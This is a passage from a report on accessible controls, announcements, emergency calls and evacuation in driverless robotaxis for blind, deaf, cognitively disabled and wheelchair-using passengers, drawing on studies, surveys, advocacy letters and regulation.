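| Deaf or hard of hearing | Sees the road but misses announcements and horns. Captions and lights can replace them | Little affected, if explanations also come as text or sign language | Can press any button but may be unable to use a voice call. Text or sign-language video can replace it |
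| Deafblind | Feels only movement. A phone can vibrate and pass messages to a braille display | Needs a helper who can reply through that phone | Needs raised buttons that confirm a press by touch |
| Cognitive disability or dementia | May see and hear a message but not follow or remember it. Short messages that repeat on request can help | May mistake a normal stop for a danger, or the reverse. A calm helper can explain | May not know which control to use. A few controls with one effect each can help |
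| Speech disability | Not affected | Not affected | Cannot rely on voice commands or calls. Buttons and text can replace them |

Judging is the hardest of the three to replace. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched driving videos with explanations that were sometimes wrong. In one example, the car announced that it was merging right because of a cyclist when it was slowing for a pedestrian. A blind passenger could feel that the car had slowed instead of merging, but could not tell that it had slowed for a pedestrian. An ADS that misreads the road will also describe it wrongly, so a passenger who doubts an explanation needs to be able to ask a person.

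### What blind passengers mean by control

In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (October 2025), Ma, Gomez and colleagues reported on six focus groups with 16 blind and low-vision people in one Australian city. Seven were totally blind, and the average age was 56. To imitate a driverless ride, each group rode for about 45 minutes in an eight-seat van whose driver never spoke to them. Back in the laboratory, participants handled a vibrating disc, a heat pad, modelling clay and other objects that represented different kinds of touch display.

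For participants, control mostly meant making higher-level decisions about the trip. They wanted the vehicle to tell them about detours and delays and let them respond. If told of an accident ahead, one participant would ask, "Is there another way?" A robotaxi could respond by reading out two routes with their arrival times before committing to either.

Participants raised safety first. They wanted to be able to find the door handles and to know whether the doors were locked and would open in an emergency. One worried about being trapped behind locked doors after an accident. Another warned that a door that opens automatically could hit a blind person, or that the person could walk into it expecting it to be closed. A third criticised Tesla's flush handles, because blind people find a handle by running a hand along the door.

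Only some participants talked about control, and they did so when the researchers prompted them. They also knew that a human was driving, so they may have worried less about the driving than they would in a robotaxi. The study gives good evidence of what blind passengers want to be asked about, but little evidence of how they would react when an ADS makes a mistake.

A few participants wanted to sit in the driver's seat, which Waymo and Tesla forbid. One had always dreamed of driving. The National Federation of the Blind's *From the Backseat to the Driver's Seat* describes how Mark Riccobono, later the federation's president, drove a car independently at the Daytona speedway in 2011 using non-visual information. The federation argues that blind people could not drive because nobody had built technology to give them the information they needed. Robotaxi designers should not assume that blindness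 makes someone a passive rider.

People who have ridden in automated cars report more basic problems. Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman (2026), in *Navigating Toward AI*, surveyed 1,735 US adults for the American Foundation for the Blind. Of these adults, 165 had ridden in an automated car. Of the 35 blind and low-vision riders, 49% said the ride was fully accessible, compared with 75% of sighted riders. Common complaints were trouble finding the car, missing audio cues and unsafe places to get out. One rider could not use the screens in the cabin, and another wanted "some way of ensuring it was safe to get out".

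With only 35 riders, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Of the 165 riders, 56% had ridden in a Waymo and 41% in a self-driving Tesla. Tesla had opened its robotaxi service only weeks before the survey began, so many of the Tesla riders had probably been in a private car with a person at the wheel. That person could have answered their questions, so the survey may understate the problems of riding without a driver.

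### How much the car should say

Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested three levels of spoken and other audio information. The lowest level covered only safety, the middle level added the car's manoeuvres and the trip's progress, and the highest added sights and a description of the destination. Twelve people with visual impairments and 23 sighted people each watched three six-minute videos of the same automated ride.

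Average trust rose from 3.10 out of 5 at the lowest level to 3.97 at the middle level, then barely changed, at 3.94, at the highest. Visually impaired participants rated the system less practical at the highest level than at the middle one. This suggests that a middle level is a good default, but the evidence is not strong, because participants watched a video at home and did not experience braking, an unfamiliar street or a real need to get out. The answers probably date from about 2021, since one question asked whether autonomous driving would arrive within ten years, "by 2031".

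Participants disagreed about how much information the car should give. One wanted to switch off the sightseeing information, while a blind participant wanted more detail, including the car's speed and the percentage of the trip completed. A sighted participant said announcing pedestrians could make people more anxious, because they would worry whenever they saw a pedestrian the car hadn't announced. Designers should therefore avoid announcing some events of a given kind but not others.

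Participants in Ma and colleagues' study wanted most information only on request. They found constant updates stressful, and some felt that descriptions of things they could not see were "mocking" them. One wanted a "tourist mode" for passengers who enjoy commentary. They did want an explanation after hard braking, and one suggested being able to ask, "What just happened?"

Software can try to decide when an explanation is needed. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a language model explains the car's action only if, for a safety reason, the action clearly conflicts with the passenger's request or delays it. For example, it would explain why the car was slowing after the passenger had asked it to go faster. This avoids unnecessary explanations, but a blind passenger who has made no request also needs to know why the car has stopped. The model also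 does not consider objects more than 50 m away, a distance a car travels in 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so it could not give early warning of a closed road.

A better default is to announce anything the passenger can act on and to explain any sudden movement or stop. Everything else can wait until the passenger asks. Waymo's *Accessibility features*, an undated help page, lists three levels of announcements (Descriptive, All and Reduced) and advises passengers to choose one before they request a ride. Passengers should also be able to change the level during a trip, since they may not know how much detail they need until something confusing happens. The lowest level should still include every safety message.

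### Speech, touch and vibration

Spoken information needs no training, and most of Ma and colleagues' participants preferred it, but it is slow, easy to miss in a noisy cabin and gone once spoken. Touch can help convey where things are, particularly when passengers get out.

In *Light My Way*, Meinhardt, von Abel and colleagues (2025) built PathFinder, a device that sits beside the car door. A needle points towards the destination, and five buttons rise to show obstacles in different directions. Pressing a raised button plays a description of the obstacle. A separate car-shaped button repeats the arrival announcement, and a longer press gives more detail.

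Sixteen blind and visually impaired people tried PathFinder and a speech-only system in a simulated car. On average, they rated mental demand at 7.8 with PathFinder and 11.1 with speech alone. Seven participants said the spoken information was overwhelming, but one found the touch controls so distracting that he struggled to listen. Ratings of usability and awareness of the surroundings did not differ significantly. All five people from the workshop that shaped the design also took part in the test, which may have helped PathFinder's scores.

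Participants spent nearly two minutes exploring their surroundings with either system before they felt ready to leave. That is fine on an ordinary trip but much too long if the car is on fire. In an emergency, the car should give a single instruction, such as "Get out on the right. The kerb is beside you." Two participants also noted that the systems announced cyclists and pedestrians but never said when they had passed. The car should therefore follow a warning such as "Wait, bicycle" with "Clear now" once the cyclist has passed.

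Many of Ma and colleagues' participants doubted that elaborate touch displays were worthwhile. They saw no use for a seat that vibrates when a lorry is nearby, because they could do nothing about the lorry. Others feared forgetting what each vibration meant. But one thought a raised map might help as the car parked, which fits Meinhardt and colleagues' results. The participants were judging everyday objects instead of a working system, so their doubts are better evidence against complicated codes than against touch displays in general. A sensible rule is to use vibration only to mean "There is a new message" and raised shapes for anything the passenger has to find.

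### Buttons in the same place every time

In Ma and colleagues' video, participants check seats by hand before sitting down, and they touch the doors and handles around them. The best place for an emergency button is therefore somewhere passengers already touch, such as the door armrest just in front of the handle, where a passenger who finds the handle on boarding will also find the button.

The stop and call buttons should differ in shape as well as position. A large round stop button and a smaller square call button, for example, would be easy to tell apart. Braille labels are useful but not enough, because many blind people do not read braille. A teacher who took part in Ma and colleagues' study said that most children rely much more on voice after they leave school.

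Electrek reports that Waymo's Ojai has braille markings. On an older, undated page, Waymo listed braille labels for starting the ride, pulling over and calling for assistance among features in development. Braille can label a fixed button, but it is little help for Waymo's stop and call controls, which are on a touchscreen whose layout changes.

A blind passenger who booked the ride can use a phone instead of a button in the cabin. In an interview with Disability and Progress (2025), a speaker describing Waymo's service said that its app can unlock the car, start the ride and contact support, and that it works with screen readers, which read aloud what is on a phone's display. Guests may not have the ride on their phones, so the cabin should still have a button.

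Screen-reader users also benefit from a fixed layout. Waymo (2022) described a row of app buttons that changed order during the trip to put the most relevant ones first. This may help sighted riders, but a screen-reader user who has learned that Pull over is the third button could select the wrong one. The app can keep the stop and call buttons in fixed positions and reorder the rest.

Buttons should also be in the same place in every company's vehicles. A blind passenger has to search the ceiling in a Zoox or a Cybercab and a screen in a Waymo. A standard position would let passengers learn it once, just as they expect a seat-belt buckle beside the hip.

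### When the car stops and a blind passenger does not know why

Suppose a blind woman is riding alone when the car stops because a van is blocking the road. She may think she has arrived and step out into traffic. The car should handle the stop in this order.

1. **As it brakes**, it says, "Stopping. Van blocking the road." If the ADS does not know the cause, the car should admit it.
2. **Once it is standing still**, it says, "This is not your destination. Please stay in the car."
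3. **A few seconds later**, it tells her what happens next and where the danger is: "Waiting to pass. Traffic on the left."
4. **After a minute**, it confirms that it is still waiting. After that, it speaks only when something changes, and always before it moves off.
5. **At any time**, she can ask, "What just happened?", "Where are we?", "Are the doors locked?", "Is there another way?" or "Say that again."
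6. **If she doubts the answers or hears nothing**, she presses the call button, which she must be able to find by touch. The person who answers should be able to see what the car's cameras see.
7. **If she has to get out**, the car or the helper tells her which side is safer. She must be able to find the handle and its mechanical release by touch, even with the power off.

The call button matters most once the car has stopped. Pressing the stop button should still keep the car in place while the passenger gets out.

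Word order matters too. One of Colley and colleagues' announcements about an accident is 42 words long and doesn't mention stopping until the twenty-fourth word. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, the message lasts 17 seconds, and the passenger waits nearly ten seconds to hear that the car is stopping. Saying "Stopping. Accident ahead. Waiting for the other lane to clear" takes four seconds.

Waymo's assistant would be little help to a blind passenger because it has no driving data and starts from an icon on the screen. An assistant for blind passengers needs a physical start button and a feed of reports from the automated driving system, but it does not need the power to change the driving.

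### Text and sign language for deaf passengers

A deaf passenger can watch the road and press the stop button, but may miss a spoken response. If the button opens a voice call and staff ask "Are you in danger?" only through the speakers, the passenger may not know that staff have asked a question, and staff who hear no reply may conclude that the passenger has collapsed.

Every spoken message should also appear as a caption for deaf passengers. Waymo's help page describes screens that show these captions and display a message if support staff need to call the passenger. Passengers can also reach support by text. The page does not explain whether an urgent text reaches staff as quickly as a voice call. Operators should set the same time limit for answering both.

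Unlike speech, a caption can stay on the screen until the event is over. But a deaf passenger may be looking at a phone or signing with a friend, so an urgent caption needs a flashing light or a vibration to draw attention. Zoox's staff confirm a pull-over request by voice before the vehicle stops. For a deaf passenger, the screen should show the same question and accept a tap as the answer. If nobody answers, the vehicle should pull over anyway.

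Typing is slow in an emergency. A frightened passenger who types 20 words a minute would need 45 seconds to type a 15-word message, but only six seconds to say it at 150 words a minute. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 625 m in those 45 seconds. The screen should therefore first show large buttons such as "Fire", "Ill", "Attacked" and "Car driving badly", and offer typing afterwards. These buttons would also help people who cannot speak clearly or do not want an attacker to hear the call.

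Some deaf people use sign language more easily than written English. They need a video link to staff who sign or to an interpreter, with a camera that shows both hands and enough light to see them at night. The passenger should not have to hold a phone, because signing usually takes both hands. Finding an interpreter takes time, so the call should start immediately as text and add video when the interpreter joins.

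A deaf passenger may also not hear instructions that police or fire crews shout through the window. A remote helper who can hear the crew through the outside microphone could type the instructions onto the cabin screen. The American Foundation for the Blind's *February 2026 Comments on NHTSA Safety Portfolio* (2026) asks the road safety regulator to study this problem, including how a car, app or company could help first responders communicate in text or American Sign Language.

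Research on deaf people and automated vehicles has also included pedestrians. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to test displays and sounds on the outside of vehicles with 32 people, half of them deaf or hard of hearing. The findings are useful for road crossing, but they cannot show whether a seated passenger would notice a caption during a sudden stop.

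Deafblind passengers may be unable to use speech or an ordinary screen. The American Foundation for the Blind says in its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026) that many will rely on the accessibility features of their own phones to contact an operator or a first responder. The operator should therefore send every cabin message to the phone as text, which a braille display can show. The stop button should also confirm a press by touch, as a railway alarm handle does by locking in place.

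### Plain prompts for cognitive disabilities and dementia

A passenger with an intellectual disability may not understand "Proceeding to an alternative stopping location" even if they hear it clearly. "The car is looking for a place to stop" is easier. Each message should contain one fact or one instruction, and the car should use the same words for the same event on every trip. A Repeat button in a fixed place would let passengers hear a message again without having to explain that they missed it.

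The controls, like the wording, need to be consistent. The Cybercab's door lever has several effects, which makes it a poor design for someone who is easily confused. A door that needs two pulls could also cause trouble, so the warning on the first pull should include "Pull again to open", both spoken and shown in text by the handle.

A person with dementia may forget the destination during the ride, or notice the empty driver's seat and become frightened. The screen could show a picture of the destination beside the words "Going home. 5 minutes." A Repeat button would play the same message. If the passenger calls staff three times with the same question, staff should answer it each time, and their notes should show that the passenger has asked before.

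Changing the destination is riskier. A passenger with dementia may ask to go home and give the address of a house they left twenty years ago, and an ADS that is working correctly could take them there. An operator could let passengers name a trusted contact in advance, and have staff speak to the passenger and the contact when an unexpected change seems to come from confusion. Staff should not refuse every change, because a person with dementia may have good reasons to go somewhere else.

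In *An Autonomous Driving System*, Padmanaban, Jachim and colleagues (2021) designed a vehicle and an app for autistic people and their caregivers. Their research with caregivers identified needs for safety, monitoring and updates, individual preferences, comfort, trust and reliability. Caregivers may want more monitoring than an autistic adult would choose, so designers need to ask the passengers too.

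### What disability organisations ask for

A draft bill allowed information "through visual, auditory, or haptic displays, or other methods", where haptic means by touch. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities (CCD, 2019), a coalition of US organisations, wanted "and" in place of "or", because a vehicle with only a screen could otherwise meet the requirement while excluding blind passengers. It also asked for other methods for people with cognitive disabilities, and for access without a smartphone.

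The American Foundation for the Blind has made more specific requests to the regulator, including that blind passengers be told why a vehicle has stopped suddenly. It suggests touch controls to help them find the operator call button quickly. It also wants an emergency door release that a blind person can find, a person with a cognitive disability can understand and a person with weak hands can use. The foundation's survey team recommends emergency systems with enough redundancy to work for people with any of these disabilities, and design teams that include disabled engineers and testers.

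In its *Letter for the Record* (2026), the Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities asks Congress for binding rules on accessible interfaces and for accessibility to be part of any safety case. The letter's signatories include organisations of blind, deaf and autistic people. The American Council of the Blind's *Draft Disability Access in AVs and Motor Vehicles Bill* would require such rules within four years. It defines the interface as the means a person uses to make strategic choices, such as the destination or a stop along the way.

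That definition matches what Ma and colleagues' participants wanted, but an emergency stop or a call for help is not clearly a strategic choice. A company might therefore argue that the rules on accessible interfaces do not cover those controls. The drafters could prevent this argument by naming both controls and the door release.

### Independence and help from other people

Driverless vehicles spare blind passengers from drivers who refuse guide dogs, but also take away the help that drivers give. The foundation's July testimony reports that some users think they will give up having a dog because of such refusals. *Rethinking Accessible Prototyping Methods for Blind and Visually Impaired Passengers* (2025) points out that blind people often rely on sighted drivers to tell them about traffic and to help them understand their surroundings when they get out.

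Not all of the participants in Ma and colleagues' study equated independence with travelling alone. One wanted to take his partner out without her having to drive. He also wanted to call Aira, a service that connects blind people with human interpreters, and let the interpreter use the car's cameras. This would give the passenger a second opinion from someone who does not work for the operator. The passenger should decide when the interpreter can use the cameras, and the operator should limit that access to the current ride.

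The Autism Society of America's marketing chief told ABC7 that getting to appointments without depending on a relative or friend builds confidence. A service that required every autistic passenger to bring a companion would remove that benefit. But other passengers may need someone with them, particularly in an emergency. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities' *Accessibility Considerations to Ensure Access and Safety for Disabled Travelers* (2025) recommends research into the value of keeping staff on public transport to help people find their way and deal with emergencies.

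If the passenger agrees, a companion, such as a relative, could receive the car's position and join a call to staff. The companion should not be able to cancel the passenger's emergency stop or block a call, because some carers abuse the disabled people they look after. The car should also tell the passenger, in a form they understand, when anyone is watching remotely.

### Whether passengers should have to disclose a disability

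A blind traveller wrote for the American Council of the Blind that riding in a Waymo was the first time in a long time they had not felt like a passenger with a "special request". That is a good argument against requiring passengers to declare a disability before they can get a usable control. Some passengers fear discrimination, some have no diagnosis, and others become disabled during a ride, for example when they lose their glasses in a crash.

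Disclosing a disability can still be useful. Staff who know that a passenger is deaf will not mistake silence for unconsciousness, and a fire crew can bring the right kind of help. The operator can get most of this benefit by asking what the passenger prefers, such as "Contact me by text", without asking why. Waymo rightly makes its announcement settings available to all riders, though a guest may have to ride with the settings the account holder chose.

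Preferences can reveal a disability too. Someone who always asks for full narration and uses a screen reader is probably blind. The Consortium wants companies to get permission before they share a passenger's disability status or use it commercially. The same protection should cover settings that would let a company guess that status. Staff could see the relevant preference when a call opens and lose access when the case closes.

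Every vehicle should have raised buttons, captions and a Repeat button, so that nobody has to request them. An operator needs advance notice only for help it cannot build into the vehicle, such as an interpreter for a particular sign language. A passenger who gave no notice should still be able to stop the vehicle, reach a person by text and open the door.

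## Controls and evacuation for passengers with limited mobility

For most passengers, getting out means opening the door. A passenger who rides in a wheelchair also has to release the chair from the floor, deploy a ramp and find level ground at the bottom. A frail passenger may be able to walk but not to pull a stiff lever, step down to the road or hurry. Today, human drivers help with most of these tasks.

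### The driver's other jobs

Waymo sends wheelchair users a van with a human driver. The driver helps them in and out and secures both the chair and the person, according to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*. Drivers cannot help for long outside the van, for example by signing a passenger in at a hospital.

| Task | What a driver does | Who or what does it with no driver |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the kerb | Looks for level pavement with room for the ramp | The ADS, using maps and sensors. A remote assistant can check the camera view |
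| Deploying the ramp | Unfolds it or works a lift | A motor or winch |
| Getting up the ramp | Pushes the chair | The passenger's arms, the chair's motor or a winch |
| Securing the chair | Hooks four straps to it | A docking station in the floor |
| Fastening the belt | Reaches across the passenger | A motorised arm |
| Steadying a frail walker | Offers an arm and carries bags | Nobody. Grab handles and a stop close to the kerb help |
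| Evacuation | Releases the chair and pushes it out | Nobody on board. The passenger, a passer-by or a fire crew |

Lowering a ramp is easier to automate than securing a wheelchair. May Mobility (2021) described a shuttle with an automatic, winch-operated ramp, but the wheelchair was held at four corners by floor straps, which a helper normally attaches. A photograph in New Mobility's *Wheelchair-Accessible Autonomous Vehicles Are Here. Now What?* shows straps pulling a woman's wheelchair up a ramp while a man pushes from behind.

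For people who can walk only a little, Waymo has a setting that minimises walking, even if the ride takes longer. It also makes the car much less likely to stop on the wrong side of the street. Waymo warns passengers of a long walk before they request a ride, but this warning cannot account for an unplanned stop. If a car pulls over 300 m short of the destination, a healthy adult walking at 1.3 m/s needs about four minutes to cover the distance, while a frail person walking at 0.5 m/s needs ten minutes.

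### Which services carry wheelchair users

No American robotaxi operator had solved wheelchair access in July 2026, according to *Tesla confirms purpose-built wheelchair-accessible Robotaxi is under development* (Alvarez, 2026). Waymo's arrangements in October still relied on human drivers. Passengers in San Francisco and Los Angeles order an accessible van in the app, and those in Phoenix call support. In Las Vegas, they must phone one of three cab companies themselves. *Duckworth Pushes Tesla and Waymo to Ensure Autonomous Vehicles Are Safe*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, notes that none of Waymo's accessible vehicles can secure a wheelchair automatically.

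In September Streetsblog (2026) reported that Waymo had no contract for accessible rides in Nevada, where the law requires them on request, and that most other driverless companies there passed such requests to human-driven services such as Uber and Lyft. Those services may not provide a ride either. NOTUS's *D.C.’s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?* reports that Kelly Mack, who orders accessible Ubers and Lyfts in Washington, expects most of them to cancel. Nevada has also approved 1,000 driverless vehicles for Aviari, an Uber subsidiary, but a disability activist told News From The States that she had found no evidence that the vehicles would take complex power wheelchairs.

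Tesla's Austin app sent wheelchair users to CapMetro Access and Lone Star Medical Transportation, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi App Confirms Wheelchair-Accessible Rides Are Coming* (2025). In July 2026 the company told Washington's council that it was developing an accessible vehicle but gave no date, according to Electrek's *Tesla says it’s building a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi in Texas*. Tesla promotes the Cybercab's seat height, which makes it easier to transfer from a wheelchair. Transferring suits some people, but it separates them from their chair, which somebody else has to load. After an unexpected stop, the passenger can open the door but can't leave until somebody unloads the chair.

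May Mobility comes closest to an accessible driverless service. It runs automated minivans with wheelchair ramps. New Mobility reported that the company would keep an operator on board these minivans to help passengers, even after removing operators from its other vehicles. May Mobility's instructions for police and fire crews in Arlington, Texas, where it planned to run minivans from 2026, still provide for an operator on board.

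### Docking a wheelchair without help

*Independent Safety for Wheelchair Users in Automated Vehicles* (Klinich, Orton and colleagues, 2022) describes a van in which wheelchair users could secure themselves. The University of Michigan's transport researchers and May Mobility built it from a Ford Transit, and a human drove it during the tests.

Existing docking systems usually lock onto a bolt under the wheelchair, and the bolt can catch on the ground. In the Michigan van, the passenger instead secured the chair by two attachments at its back, made to a published standard shape. As with a trailer hitch, any chair with the attachments fits any vehicle with matching anchors.

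1. The passenger backs into the space, watching a picture from an overhead camera on a screen in front.
2. The passenger presses a button, and two hooks move outwards until they catch the attachments. Each hook has its own motor, so the chair need not be centred. One hook might travel 10 cm and the other 15 cm.
3. Lights on the anchor go out to confirm that the hooks have engaged.
4. The passenger presses another control, and an arm that has been holding the seat belt out of the way swings down, lays the belt across the passenger and locks to the floor.

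Twelve regular wheelchair users tried the system on rides of 10 to 12 minutes, and all docked successfully in every trial. Boarding took an average of 89 seconds in a manual wheelchair and just over three minutes in a power wheelchair, not counting time on the lift. Only three participants were used to power wheelchairs, which partly explains the difference. UMTRI's *Development of an Automated Wheelchair Tiedown and Occupant Restraint System* reports an earlier laboratory test with eight wheelchair users, in which boarding took less than two minutes on average in every layout.

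Unlike the docking system, the belt is not close to being usable independently. Only about half the participants had an acceptable fit, and the lap belt sat too high in 8 of 31 trials. In a crash, a belt across the abdomen instead of the pelvis can cause internal injuries. Almost everyone guided the belt by hand as its arm came down, which a person with paralysed arms could not do.

Crash tests gave better results. Both wheelchairs met every applicable requirement in a frontal test about as severe as the American one for child seats. The dummy's head moved forward 243 mm in the manual chair and 364 mm in the power chair, against a limit of 650 mm. UMTRI also ran eight tests of crashes on the side of the vehicle away from the passenger, using an airbag designed to keep the passenger in the wheelchair. UMTRI's *Evaluation of Wheelchair Tiedown Loads* points out that a carmaker cannot simply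 replace a seat with a pair of hooks, because a wheelchair can weigh much more than the seat.

The main obstacle is that few wheelchairs have the attachments. Over four years, the Michigan team designed attachments for five models. The van can also hold other wheelchairs with straps, but somebody has to be there to fasten them.

### Buttons within reach

Once the hooks engage, the passenger cannot roll or turn the chair towards a button, and the belt limits leaning. A ceiling button like those in the Zoox and the Cybercab would be out of reach for many wheelchair users. Klinich and colleagues placed their controls using measurements of wheelchair users' reach, and left spare cable so that a passenger could pull the controls closer. The docking buttons are soft raised cylinders that a person can press with a fist. Stop and call buttons could use the same placement, spare cable and button design.

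A designer could place every button beside the passenger instead of in front, between 40 and 120 cm above the floor. Each button should need no more than 22 N of force, roughly what it takes to lift 2.2 kg, and work with one closed fist, without twisting. These are working assumptions, and figures from the accessibility standard that applies where the vehicle runs should replace them.

A twist-and-push emergency stop fails this test even if it turns easily. A hinged cover also fails if the passenger needs a fingertip to lift it. A button that must be held for two seconds doesn't work for someone with a tremor, because a hand that shakes five times a second keeps breaking contact and restarting the timer. Software can fix this by adding up the contact time, for example by accepting a total of one second of contact within any three-second period.

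The earlier invented figures show why a company might still choose a guard that some passengers cannot work. On a million rides on slow streets, passengers make 10,000 test presses and have 100 real emergencies. If a guard prevents half the test presses, at one unit of harm each, it prevents 5,000 units of harm. If 5% of passengers cannot work it, five emergencies go unanswered, at 20 units each, which adds 100 units. The guard prevents 50 times as much harm as it causes, but the same few people are left without an emergency stop on every ride. The designer should therefore require a stop that every passenger can use, and choose only among guards that meet that requirement.

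| Remedy | Whom it helps | When it fails | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate buttons on both sides of the wheelchair space | People with a short reach or one working arm | The passenger can use neither hand | Every accessible vehicle |
| Speech | People with tremor or paralysis | Unclear speech, noise, or coughing in smoke | As a second way to stop or call |
| The passenger's own switch | People who control a wheelchair by head, chin or breath | The vehicle has no matching connection, or the plug comes loose | A socket or wireless link at the wheelchair space |
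| The passenger's phone | People whose phone is already set up for them | A flat battery, no signal, or a phone that slides away under braking | Trip changes and calls |
| Longer time limits | People who move or speak slowly | A passenger has collapsed, and the wait delays help | Boarding, doors and on-screen questions, but never the stop itself |

Duplicate buttons should come first because they need no preparation. For someone who cannot use either hand, a personal switch is more dependable than speech if the vehicle tests the connection before it moves off. The passenger would press the switch once while the vehicle is parked and hear "Your stop switch is working."

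Time limits matter most at the kerb. If a car drives off after five minutes, a passenger who takes three minutes to board has little time for a second attempt at docking. Waymo's passengers can ask support staff to delay the car's departure. An accessible vehicle should automatically pause the departure timer while the ramp is down.

### Smoke in a stopped vehicle

Suppose a wheelchair user is alone in a van like the Michigan prototype, but with a ramp instead of a lift. The van has stopped, and smoke starts to fill the cabin. Klinich and colleagues measured how long people took to remove the belt, release the hooks and reach the exit. The other figures in the table are assumptions. For a power failure, the assumptions are that the belt and hooks have hand releases that take twice as long, and that the passenger can push the ramp out by hand.

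| Step, in seconds | Manual wheelchair, electricity on | Power wheelchair, electricity on | Manual wheelchair, electricity off | Power wheelchair, electricity off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the smoke and react (assumed) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Remove the belt | 30 | 36 | 60 (assumed) | 72 (assumed) |
| Release the hooks | 5 | 5 | 10 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) |
| Open the door and deploy the ramp (assumed) | 0, because it happens meanwhile | 0, because it happens meanwhile | 60 | 60 |
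| Reach the ramp | 26 | About 60 | 26 | About 60 |
| Go down the ramp (assumed) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **81** | **About 120** | **176** | **About 220** |

Suppose also that a passenger can survive in the cabin for two minutes. With the electricity on, the person in the manual wheelchair gets out with 39 seconds to spare, and the person in the power wheelchair has no margin. With the electricity off, neither gets out in time. A fire crew that arrives four minutes after the call is too late for both.

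The measured times probably understate how long the system would take in real use. Participants were calm, had watched a video on how it worked, and could all move from one wheelchair to another, which many people with severe disabilities cannot do. In the power wheelchair, the belt usually caught on the seatback or armrests as the arm removed it, and every participant had to help free it.

Smoke and a loss of electricity may also have the same cause. The Michigan van, like most electric vehicles, has its batteries under the floor, and a fire there could fill the cabin with smoke and cut the power. A designer should not assume that the two faults are unrelated and will almost never happen together.

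The prototype itself would do worse than the table. The belt arm has a manual release, but Klinich and colleagues describe none for the hooks, and the lift runs on motorised tracks. If the electricity failed, a passenger might be able to take off the belt but still be locked to the floor. Several participants strongly preferred a ramp to a lift for everyday use. A ramp would also help in an evacuation, because springs or gravity can unfold it without power.

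The hooks that hold the wheelchair should not open automatically when the vehicle's electricity fails, because a crash can cut the electricity while the chair still needs to be held in place. A spring-loaded handle beside the passenger could release the hooks and the belt together. If releasing them took 10 seconds and opening a spring-loaded ramp took 15, a person in a power wheelchair could get out in about 105 seconds without the vehicle's electricity, and a person in a manual wheelchair in about 71. Someone who cannot pull the handle needs a switch with a small backup battery.

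A second handle, on the outside of the vehicle, would let a passer-by help before the fire crew arrives. Waymo can already play messages through its cars' outside speakers. An accessible vehicle could announce, "Wheelchair user inside. Pull the red handle by the door," while staff tell the fire service the same thing.

A transport provider should test these releases with passengers who have limited strength before running the vehicle without an attendant. Until the slowest passengers it accepts can get out in the time available, May Mobility's arrangement, with an operator on board, is safer.

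### Stopping where the ramp works

A person who can walk can get out almost anywhere the door opens, but a ramp needs enough space and ground at the right height. Suppose a van's floor is 35 cm above the road, the kerb is 15 cm high and the ramp is 1.2 m long. At the kerb, the ramp drops 20 cm at an angle of about 10 degrees. If the van stops in its lane, the ramp drops 35 cm at about 17 degrees, and a wheelchair could tip or roll out of control.

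At the kerb, the passenger also needs about 1.5 m beyond the ramp to turn, so the ramp and turning space together take up 2.7 m of clear pavement. A tree or a row of bins can make the spot unusable. A ramp at the back avoids this. May Mobility's vans in Minnesota have one, as pictured in Wheelchair Travel's *New Autonomous Vehicles with a Wheelchair Ramp Debut in Minnesota*. But a rear ramp brings the passenger down into the road, and a car waiting 2 m behind can block it. Klinich and colleagues report that people who use mobility devices prefer to board from the pavement.

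A wheelchair user who gets out into the road may be unable to leave it if there is no dropped kerb nearby. On a motorway, walking passengers can climb over the barrier and wait behind it, but a wheelchair user would be stuck on the hard shoulder. Unless there is fire, smoke or an attacker inside, a wheelchair user is probably safer staying in the vehicle.

Waymo's account of how its cars choose stopping places does not mention ramp space or dropped kerbs. This matters little while wheelchair users travel in human-driven vans, but Waymo would have to address both before carrying wheelchair users in driverless ones. Driveways are also worth mapping, because the Michigan team stopped alongside participants' driveways to use the lift and picked up everyone, including one person whose driveway had no dropped kerb.

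The ADS can detect a wheelchair user from the engaged hooks, so nobody has to declare a disability. For an ordinary drop-off, it should stop only where the ramp works. For a pull-over request, it should offer a choice: "The ramp will not fit here. The next place is 40 seconds away. Keep going?" The choice matters because a passenger who feels sick may only want the vehicle to stand still with the door open.

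A fire can justify driving on for longer than the three seconds recommended earlier for finding a place to make an emergency stop. Suppose the ADS has identified a suitable place 200 m ahead. At 50 km/h, the van reaches it and stops in about 16 seconds, and a passenger in a manual wheelchair is outside about 71 seconds later. If the van instead stops immediately beside a wall that blocks the ramp, that passenger has to wait at least four minutes for the fire crew. A passenger who can walk would be better off if the van stopped immediately.

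This exception should apply only when a smoke sensor has detected a fire or the passenger has reported one, the vehicle can still drive, and the ADS has already identified the place. If the passenger pressed the button because the van was driving dangerously, the ADS should stop as it would for anyone else, since another 200 m could be fatal.

A breakdown can strand a wheelchair user even without a fire. Michele Riva walked home when his Waymo stopped during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo's staff can send another robotaxi after an interrupted trip, but a wheelchair user needs an accessible van, which may be far away or stuck in the same traffic. The operator should send one as soon as the vehicle reports that it cannot continue, without waiting for the passenger to call.

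## What the law requires

If a driverless van stalls and a wheelchair user cannot get out, the operator may have broken the law in one country but not in another. Vehicle-approval rules govern what a manufacturer must build, operating permits govern what the operator must do on the road, and disability law limits whom it may exclude. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for vehicles with drivers, so few mention passenger controls.

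The table shows the law as of early December 2026. "Permit" means that the duty depends on the conditions an authority sets when it allows the service to run.

| Jurisdiction | Stop | Emergency call | Way out | Accessible versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, a request for a minimal risk manoeuvre | Yes, if a remote operator is part of the safety concept | Yes, once the vehicle stands still | Not in the section on passengers |
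| Germany | As in the EU, for vehicles with EU approval | Staff must contact passengers when the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition | As in the EU, for vehicles with EU approval | A share of accessible vehicles in larger taxi fleets |
| United Kingdom | Permit | Permit | Ordinary door rules; permit | Operators must report what they do for disabled passengers |
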